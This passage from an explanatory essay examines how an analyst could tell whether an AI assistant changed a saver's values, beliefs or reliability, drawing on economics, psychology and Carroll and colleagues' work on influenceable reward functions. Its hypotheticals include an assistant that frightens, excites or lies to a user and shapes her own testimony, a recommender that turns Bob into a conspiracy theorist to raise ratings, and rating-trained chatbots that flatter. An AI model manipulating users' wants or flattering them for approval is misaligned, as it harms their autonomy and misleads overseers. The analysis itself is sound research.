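Outside the laboratory, an analyst can't set what a saver wants, but can collect more evidence about her, most simply by observing more of her choices. In the savings example, the assistant raised her chance of picking the volatile fund from 73% to 88%. Doubled reliability in her choices, a stronger belief in the prize or a greater desire for it would each explain the rise.

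Suppose the analyst now offers her the same gamble against a safe fund worth 6 to her instead of 4. If the assistant only doubled her reliability, the gamble is still worth 5 to her, so she turns it down more reliably and takes it 12% of the time. If the assistant raised her belief to 0.6 or the worth of the prize to 12, the gamble is worth 6 and she takes it 50% of the time. To separate these two explanations, the analyst then offers her the prize for certain against a safe 10. Her belief about the fund no longer matters, so her choice changes only if the prize's worth to her has changed. The table includes the other explanations from earlier, and the fee applies only to the original steady fund.

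| What the assistant changed | Takes the gamble over a safe 4 | Takes the gamble over a safe 6 | Takes the certain prize over a safe 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| How reliably she chooses | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| What she believes | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| How much she wants the prize | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| Her options (a fee on the steady fund) | 88% | 27% | 50% |
| Two things: she wants the prize less and thinks it much likelier | 88% | 50% | 12% |

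Every row is now different, but only if she makes all three choices with the same planner, the Boltzmann rule with a single β. The planner may have changed during the conversation, as long as she uses the same one for every choice afterwards.

An AI's influence could easily break this assumption. If the assistant had coached her only on the two original funds, her reliability would double for that choice and stay at 1 for the others. She would take the gamble over the safe 6 in 27% of cases and the certain prize in 50%, exactly as if a fee had been added to the steady fund. If the assistant had instead made the volatile fund exciting, so that her planner added 1 to the fund's worth whenever she considered it, her choices would match those of a saver whose beliefs had changed.

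The hardest case is a planner that exaggerates the prize. Suppose the talk of early retirement makes her give the prize 20% more weight whenever she has to choose, though it is worth no more to her than before. She then makes the same choices as if she wanted it 20% more, and no further choice involving the prize would reveal the difference.

In practice, a saver who makes each choice only once can't reveal a 12% tendency, so the analyst would have to study groups. But a group average of 50% could mean that everyone is undecided or that half of them always take the gamble. The analyst also has to know that the safe funds are worth 6 and 10 to the saver, and that the conversation didn't change those values.

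### Asking what she believes

The analyst could also ask the saver for the percent chance that the volatile fund will pay its prize. If the answer rises from 50 to 60, that is evidence that the saver's belief changed, and if it stays at 50, that is evidence against it. Manski recommends questions like this because he thinks choices alone are not enough to study decisions made with partial information. In his work on schooling, he found that if an analyst wrongly assumes young people take their ability into account when forecasting their earnings, the analyst may conclude that young people don't care about earnings.

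Chances stated as numbers are more informative than chances stated in words. In a pilot poll of 50 people before the 2000 American presidential election, ten said they would "probably" vote, but the chances they gave ranged from 40% to 100%.

These answers vary a lot between people. In survey results that Manski reports, 3,257 people gave the percent chance that a mutual-fund investment would rise in value. The average answer was 42, with a standard deviation of 28.6. With that much variation, a trial would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Some of the variation reflects lasting differences between people. When interviewers asked again after six months, people who had answered ten points higher than others still answered about four points higher on average.

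The normative assumption here is that the chance a person reports is the one her planner uses. Manski mostly takes this for granted. But a saver could repeat the assistant's figure but buy on a hunch, or work out a figure afterwards to justify her purchase.

A bet can test whether her beliefs about the fund changed. The analyst offers her a choice between £10 if the fund pays out and £10 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where 55 of the urn's 100 balls are red. If she believed the fund had a 50% chance of paying out before the conversation and a 60% chance after it, she should switch from the urn to the fund. Both bets pay £10, so how much she wants the money doesn't affect her choice. Her choice can still be affected if she enjoys backing the fund, or if she already owns it and would rather have a bet that pays when the fund doesn't.

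### Testing how she chooses when her aim is known

To check her reliability, the analyst could test her before and after the conversation, each time paying her to find the better of two made-up funds whose fees and returns take some effort to compare. If she picks the better one 73% of the time before and 88% of the time after, her reliability has doubled. If her score stays the same, better reasoning is a less likely explanation for her real purchase.

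This test assumes that she wants the payment and that the assistant did not change how much she wants it. A saver who became twice as keen on the money would improve as much on it as one whose reliability had doubled. The test also assumes that she handles made-up funds the way she handles her own savings. In the driving-game experiments, people who had learned one way of judging routes did not always use it in a new game. An assistant could teach the saver to compare fees carefully and also frighten her into rushing decisions about old age, and the test would detect only the first effect.

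Making the test more like the real decision would reduce this problem. But the more she feels her own retirement is at stake, the less sure the analyst can be that she is pursuing the payment.

### Asking what she wants, and what she wants to want

The saver could say whether the prize matters more to her than it used to. Her answer is reliable only if she knows what she wants, remembers what she wanted before, and reports both honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order changed how people assessed their own values, and other work showing that people tend to overlook their own biases. They conclude that analysts can't simply adopt a person's view of her own rationality, because it could change with her history and with the way someone presents the issue.

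People also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) give the examples of someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, and someone who dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. They argue that a recommender has to know about meta-preferences to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and criticise Carroll and colleagues' penalty on unnatural preference shifts for leaving meta-preferences out.

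Meta-preferences help to show whether a change was welcome, but not whether it was a change in values. Ashton and Franklin also suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing a user something that would change her preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. But to warn her accurately, the recommender would have to predict how her preferences would change, which requires solving the measurement problem.

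Testimony can help with the planner that exaggerates the prize. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people selected which standard rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had selected. Many wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit them.

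An analyst could do something similar with the saver by showing her what she chose before and after the conversation. If she says the talk of retirement carried her away and returns to her earlier choice, the later one was a mistake by her own standard. Relying on her answer means giving her second thoughts more authority than her first. But she may only be trying to look consistent, or the assistant's effect may have worn off for some other reason.

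### Withdrawing or disclosing the influence

The analyst could also take the assistant away and see whether the change lasts. This assumes that values last longer than excitement or social pressure. As with the donations to Save the Children, an effect that fades within months counts against a lasting change in values, but a belief may fade too. If the saver still picks the volatile fund 88% of the time, she may have new values, a lasting false belief or a new habit.

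Disclosure can also correct a specific belief. Suppose the analyst shows her the fund's record, which puts the chance of the prize at 50%, and she accepts it. If the assistant changed only her belief about that chance, she should go back to 73%. If it changed her reliability or her desire for the prize, she should stay at 88%. The result is harder to interpret if she doesn't fully accept the correction, since people sometimes keep relying on a claim after learning it is false.

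A different test is to tell her that the fund's owner paid for the assistant. She may start to doubt what the assistant said, or she may avoid the fund because she resents the company, which would be a new want created by the disclosure. Her choice after the disclosure is also a better guide to her values only if she can judge the influence fairly. She might overcorrect and reject a fund that suits her.

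### Looking at how she decided

A record of how someone reached a decision can show differences that the decision alone does not. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat it only if he holds both of the remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the money she has already staked, but she calls, so they compare hands.

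Alice may want the money and believe, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large sum, and believe, from his confidence, that he will probably beat her. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

An observer who could read the procedure in Alice's head might be able to tell whether she wants to win or lose. If she wants to win, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she wants to lose, she estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

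Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this works only if the parts of the procedure mean what their labels suggest. A program may contain a variable called "chance of winning", but nothing in a brain has a label. They also assume that Alice pursues her aim rationally, given her estimate of Bob's hand. Without that assumption, someone who calls when she expects to win could be trying to lose and making a mistake. They say that in practice people would work out what Alice wants by watching other hands, such as one where she knows Bob's cards, but that this already relies on many normative assumptions about people.

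For the saver, the nearest equivalent is a record of which pages she opened, how long she read them and what she asked the assistant. If she began comparing fees and past returns after the conversation, her reasoning probably changed. If she mostly looked at pictures of early retirement, she may now want to retire early more than she did, or the pictures may have distracted her from the risks.

### Setting aside suspect choices

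In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to use such evidence without inferring what a person wants. Roughly, they treat one option as better for her than a second if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If the saver always picked the steady fund before the conversation and always picks the volatile one after it, the rule cannot rank the two funds.

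To reach a verdict, Bernheim and Rangel would set aside choices made under *suspect* conditions, where the person misunderstood her options. She may have overlooked some, forgotten relevant facts or wrongly predicted the consequences. They would look for evidence of such misunderstanding in psychology and neuroscience, or in simple tests of what she knew. They define a mistake as a choice made under suspect conditions that conflicts with her choices under other conditions.

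One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Another draws on their earlier work on addiction. They argue that after repeated drug use, cues associated with the drug disrupt a brain system that predicts rewards, so choices made away from those cues are a better guide to the user's welfare.

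One objection is that someone has to decide which conditions are suspect. If the assistant lied about the odds, an analyst would set aside the purchase the saver made after the conversation and conclude that the steady fund was better for her. If she had never looked at the volatile fund before the conversation, the analyst would set aside her earlier purchases and conclude that the volatile fund was better. Bernheim and Rangel propose classifying doubtful conditions provisionally, checking how the conclusions change when choices made under those conditions are included or excluded, and settling serious disagreements with evidence about whether the person processed the information properly.

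This answer works well when the dispute is about facts, such as whether the saver knew the odds, but less well if the assistant frightened her while telling her only true things. Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar dispute about people who choose one thing in advance and another in the moment. Some analysts trust the advance choice because the person is at a distance from temptation, while others think people can properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. Asking the saver which choice should count would not settle the matter, because her answer would be another choice made at a distance, open to the same dispute.

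*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* is a broader critique of economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have preferred without those mistakes. It argues that this approach assumes a rational agent trapped inside each person's psychology. Bernheim and Rangel partly avoid the objection by defining welfare through choices instead of underlying aims. But that definition also means that a verdict in favour of the steady fund would not show whether the assistant had changed what the saver wants.

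### When the AI makes the choice

The saver may buy whatever the assistant recommends, in which case her purchases are evidence about the assistant. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an AI that has a fixed ranking of the options but may misread the menu by overlooking an option or adding one that isn't there. They make the weak assumption that adding options to a menu never removes any from the AI's reading of it.

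An AI might recommend the steady fund when the menu has only a steady fund and a volatile fund, then recommend the volatile one when someone adds an index fund. This would break the usual rules of rational choice, but it fits this model because the AI may have overlooked the volatile fund on the shorter menu. The AI must still consider the steady fund on the longer menu, so it ranks the volatile fund above the steady one.

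Now suppose the same AI recommends the volatile fund when the menu contains only the volatile fund and the bond fund, but recommends the steady fund when that is added. By the same reasoning, it ranks the steady fund above the volatile one. No fixed ranking combined with a permitted misreading can produce both results. Kops and Tsakas call such a pattern a *shifted cycle*, which can also involve more than two options, and prove that the model fits a set of recommendations exactly when the set contains no shifted cycles.

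Kops and Tsakas restrict the planner by allowing only certain misreadings. This lets an analyst refute the model with some data and learn part of the AI's ranking from other data. In one of their examples with three options, the analyst can infer from the recommendations that the AI ranks one option above another, but not where it ranks the third.

An analyst can recover the AI's whole ranking by assuming that its reading of one menu contains its reading of another only when the first menu actually contains the second. At worst, the AI then mixes up the names of the options in a consistent way, and the analyst can discover how by offering it one option at a time. If the analyst instead assumes only that the AI's readings are *grounded*, which ensures that it never recommends anything that isn't on the menu, the analyst can learn nothing about its ranking from its recommendations.

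These tests recover the AI's ranking. Kops and Tsakas note that this ranking could differ from a person's even if all the AI's recommendations match what the person prefers. The tests can still help explain the saver's behaviour. An analyst can present the assistant with thousands of menus without influencing anyone. If the assistant never mentions index funds, a change in the saver's options becomes a more likely explanation for her purchase.

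### When the AI also shapes the evidence

Most of these sources rely on the saver's own answers and choices, which the assistant may also have influenced. It could persuade her to say that the chance is 60%, that she has always wanted to take more risk, and that she is glad of the change. If she learns about the influence, she may ask the assistant how to interpret it. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender that obeyed people's meta-preferences could try to change those too. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, but say that nobody knows how hard they would be to change.

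A person's policy includes how she would answer any question, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers her testimony as well as her purchases. This also means that her purchase, her stated belief and her approval of the change can agree only because one conversation produced all three. In that case, they should count for much less than three independent pieces of evidence.

Before the saver meets the assistant, the analyst could record how likely she thinks various outcomes are, in percent, how much they matter to her, and which changes in herself she would welcome. Randomly assigning other savers to go without the assistant would show how much such answers change anyway. The assistant's messages are also useful evidence because they don't depend on the saver's memory or her loyalty to the assistant.

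But using her earlier answers to evaluate the change assumes that her judgment was better then. A saver who has since learned something true and important might have good reason to reject those answers.

### Reporting a range

Since each source of evidence needs an assumption, an analyst can report how much the saver's values would have changed under each plausible planner instead of giving a single figure. Manski illustrates this approach with polling. Suppose everyone will vote for one of two candidates, and 60% say they are more likely to vote for Al Gore than for George W. Bush. Each of them could have anywhere from a 50% to a 100% chance of voting for Gore, and each of the other 40% could have anywhere from a 0% to a 50% chance, so Gore's share could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. A narrower forecast requires more information or another assumption.

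The prize was worth 10 to the saver before the conversation. The table shows what it could be worth to her after the rise from 73% to 88%, assuming the steady fund is still worth 4.

| What the analyst allows | Worth of the prize afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability from 1 to 2, belief from 0.5 to 0.6 | 8.3 to 12 | −17% to +20% |
| The same reliability, but she reports a belief of 0.5 and the analyst accepts it | 10 to 12 | 0% to +20% |
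| The same belief, and tests with made-up funds put her reliability between 1 and 1.2 | 11.3 to 12 | +13% to +20% |
| The same reliability, but her real belief could be as high as 0.55 | 10.3 to 12 | +3% to +20% |
| Reliability from 1 to 1.2 and a belief of 0.5, but her planner may exaggerate the prize by up to 20% | 9.4 to 12 | −6% to +20% |

In the first row, the analyst can't tell whether she wants the prize more or less than before. If the analyst accepts her stated belief and the test results, her desire for the prize must have risen by between 13% and 20%. If her stated belief could be off by five points, the range is much wider, but she must still want the prize more. That conclusion no longer holds if her planner may exaggerate the prize.

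If the analyst allowed every possible planner, the range would include every possible change, so they have to state which planners they exclude and why. Here, they would have to justify excluding the planner that exaggerates the prize, perhaps by citing what the saver said when she looked back at her choices. Otherwise, the evidence would also fit no change in how much she wants the prize.

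## What if people have no settled values for an AI to change?

The calculations so far assume that the prize was worth exactly 10 to the saver before she talked to the assistant. But she may never have had such a figure, and there may be no fact about her that makes any one figure right. Whether an AI changed what she wants therefore depends partly on what a want is, and economists, psychologists and political theorists disagree about that.

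### Tastes that never change

One answer is to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, as Stigler and Becker (1977) recommend in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, which they define broadly enough to cover skills and information.

In their model, people combine market goods with time and skill to produce what they want for its own sake, such as the enjoyment of music. Someone who hears a lot of good music gets better at appreciating it, so enjoyment takes her less effort and she consumes more of it, though her tastes haven't changed. With heroin, by contrast, each use makes euphoria harder to produce, so a user who still wants nearly as much of it takes more heroin but gets less euphoria.

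Advertising works through knowledge, "real or fancied". Suppose the saver believes that a £10 share in the volatile fund provides two units of security in old age, so each unit costs her £5. If the assistant convinces her that a share provides two and a half units, each unit now costs her £4, and she buys more shares. The calculation is the same whether the assistant told her the truth or lied. Under this convention, an AI can change her information, her skills and the prices she faces, but not what she wants.

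Stigler and Becker say that their thesis, that tastes are stable, can't be proved directly, and they defend it as useful. They argue that assuming stable tastes makes economists keep looking for the causes of a change, and perhaps find something testable, instead of stopping at the explanation that tastes changed. For example, they expect older people to respond less than younger ones to a lasting change in their surroundings, because older people have fewer years to benefit from new skills. Their approach also suits the study of AI influence, since a changed belief or option is easier to check than a changed value.

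But the convention can't show that values stayed the same, because an analyst can always redescribe a stronger desire for early retirement as a new skill at enjoying the thought of it. The claim that people have similar tastes is just as hard to test. A field experiment that borrows the title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), found that people differed considerably on indicators such as risk-taking and confidence, but Stigler and Becker could attribute those differences to skills and experience.

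### Values made up when someone asks

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic hold that people often construct a preference when they have to choose, instead of recalling one they already have. Kanwal and Tran, who build on this research, note that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. A saver might choose a steady fund over a volatile one, yet ask for more money to give up the volatile one.

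In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then gave the most they would pay. They knew that either answer could lead to a real purchase. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* points out that the digits are random, so the groups should have had the same underlying tastes.

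Perhaps the students just didn't know much about keyboards. To test this kind of explanation, Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant 30-second noise to 132 people, most of them students. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for various lengths of time. The averages were about 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group, although everyone had already heard the noise.

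The students' valuations were only partly arbitrary, since more than 95% of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, almost anything can decide their first choice within that range, and they then keep later choices consistent with the first. This consistency makes the values look as if they had been there all along. The dollar figures are rough because each fifth had only about eleven students, and later experiments have not always found that random numbers affect prices. But the basic idea doesn't require effects this large.

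Suppose the saver had only a vague sense that the prize was worth between 8 and 13 to her. With her belief and reliability as before, she would pick the volatile fund half the time if the prize was worth 8 to her and 92% of the time if it was worth 13. Both the 73% before the conversation and the 88% after it fall within that range. The assistant may therefore have settled a question she had left open, in which case it had no earlier value to replace. But if it had persuaded her to prefer losing money to keeping it, it would have changed a settled value.

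This also complicates the advice to record people's values before they meet the assistant. The saver's first answer could become a precedent that she sticks to, and the assistant would then seem to have less influence than it has on people who weren't questioned first. An experimenter could check by asking the early questions of a random subset of savers and comparing how much the assistant influences each group.

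### No rational saver inside

Economists who treat results like these as mistakes can "purify" people's preferences and still measure welfare by how well those purified preferences are satisfied. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* for assuming that there is a rational agent inside each person.

Their objection is most persuasive when there is no mistake to correct. Suppose the saver picks whichever fund is listed first on the page, whether it is the volatile one or the steady one. She knows the odds and the fees, her arithmetic is right, and she finds the first option more appealing. Giving her more information or better arithmetic wouldn't reveal which fund she prefers. Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful and notes that people regularly choose differently in contexts that don't seem to differ in any relevant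 way.

Defenders of purification deny that they need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases its defence on *structural* rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how she reasons. Defenders could then purify her preferences by making them coherent, without claiming that the coherent version already existed in her head. This avoids the implausible psychology, but it may not give a unique answer. The saver would be coherent if she always preferred the steady fund or always preferred the volatile one.

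The split into planner and reward function resembles the view of the mind that Infante and colleagues attack. An analyst can use the split to describe someone without believing that her mind has those two parts. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees a decomposition for any policy, so finding one that fits the saver is no evidence that definite wants underlie her behavior.

### Power over what people want

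Steven Lukes, a political theorist, holds that shaping people's wants is a form of power. A company that has this power over the saver doesn't have to pressure her or hide options from her, because she willingly does what suits the company. Her satisfaction therefore doesn't prove that the company left her alone. This point is absent from the other three positions and can't be expressed under Stigler and Becker's convention.

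To say that the company shaped her wants, we need some account of what she would otherwise have wanted, but she need not have had a settled value beforehand. If she would have come to value the prize at 9 after talking to a friend, but came to value it at 12 after talking to the assistant, then the assistant affected the outcome even though she had no figure in mind beforehand.

It is harder to show that the wants she would have had without the assistant are a better guide to her interests. Banks, advertisements and her parents shaped those wants too. Someone who objects only to the assistant's influence has to explain why the other influences were acceptable, perhaps because she knew about them and could argue back.

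### Which self should judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that even if an AI knew exactly what a person would want in every state of mind she could reach, it still wouldn't be clear what the AI should do.

Carroll and colleagues describe a person's state of mind by θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The model also covers how a person in one state of mind judges actions taken while she is in another, so a saver can disapprove today of purchases she would later be glad of. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy for the AI is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

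In the paper's main example, an AI can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's ordinary self rates a step 10 if the AI does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. His converted self rates being shown them 100. Over three steps, doing nothing gets a total of 30. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories every time, his ordinary self rates the first step −100 and his converted self rates the next two 100 each, for a total of 100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him.

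Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for choosing what the AI should do.

| Standard | Whose values judge the AI's actions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's values at each moment | It can pay to change people into someone easier to please |
| Final | The values the person ends up with | One step is enough to justify converting Bob, since his earlier objections don't count |
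| Initial | The values the person starts with | It can lock those values in, or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
| Natural shifts | The values the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on them, and may still influence people in harmful ways |
| Constrained real-time | Values at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
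| Myopic | Present values, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan |
| Privileged | One set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set of values the person could come to have | One dissenting set can rule out everything except doing nothing |

Judging an AI by a person's initial values can lead it to keep the person in a life they dislike, even though it gives the AI no reason to change those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, and once he is a poet he will dislike the life. An AI that serves his initial values will push him to become a poet and keep him one. By the same standard, if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI should keep him one.

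Some of these standards resemble current practice. Recommenders that maximise engagement over time come close to the real-time standard. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies is closer to the final standard. This may help explain why these chatbots flatter people, since people rate a reply just after enjoying its flattery.

The unambiguous-improvement standard, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. Among the allowed policies, it selects one that can't be made better by one set of values without becoming worse by another. This rules out converting Bob. But it also stops an AI fitness trainer from nudging Diana to exercise when she is tired and doesn't want to be nudged, even though she would welcome the nudge once she was exercising.

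Bob's and Diana's cases have the same numbers. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, but a standard based only on the numbers has to treat them alike. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour doesn't determine a reward function. Even when all the reward functions are known, as they are here, they aren't enough to settle what the AI should do.

One could object that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases. Bob's conversion probably depends on false beliefs, and Diana's probably doesn't. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on such omissions, and that a change of belief shouldn't normally count as a change in reward. A standard that also depended on whether the AI had misled someone could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. It wouldn't help with Derek, who may know all the facts about poetry and still disagree with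 his later self.

Writing one reward function that covers every state of mind, as the twisted reward function did for the saver with and without the AI's influence, doesn't help us choose a standard either. Carroll and colleagues prove that any chosen standard can be written as a single unchanging reward function over the person's whole history. Since this works for every standard, it gives no reason to choose one over another. Stigler and Becker's stable tastes are a similar rewriting.

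### Ignorance, or nothing to know

If an analyst can't say how much the saver's desire for the prize changed, the analyst may be missing a fact, or there may be no such fact. Most of the remedies in earlier sections help only if the fact exists. If the prize had a definite worth to her, further choices, questions about her beliefs and tests with a known aim can narrow the estimate, provided their assumptions hold.

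If the saver had only a range of values for the prize, the same methods will still produce a single figure, but the questions may have helped create it. The analyst can test for this by mentioning an irrelevant number to some savers before asking, or by changing the order of the questions. If the answers change, it would be more honest to report the range as a description of the saver's values than as the analyst's uncertainty about them. Correcting false beliefs is still worthwhile, because the fund has a definite chance of paying out even if the prize has no definite worth to her.

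There may also be no single fact about what the saver wants because she has too many definite values. Suppose she firmly wanted safety before the conversation, firmly wants growth after it, and each self disapproves of the other's choice. Better measurement would make the disagreement clearer without resolving it. Asking what she would want with full information and time to reflect may not resolve it either. Franklin and colleagues point out that setting such conditions involves preferences about preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

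In that situation, it helps to decide who has authority. The saver could say in advance which later requests the assistant should refuse, or a regulator could cap how much an assistant may influence people, as the bounded-influence constraint does. Neither approach reveals what she really wants, and either can be wrong by the standards of one of her selves.

Not every case requires choosing a standard. If an assistant lies to the saver about the odds, and she ends up with a fund that both her cautious self and her bolder self would rate below her old one, the result is bad by every standard that relies on either self's values. The choice matters when her selves disagree, which is likely when the influence has worked well enough that she is glad of it.
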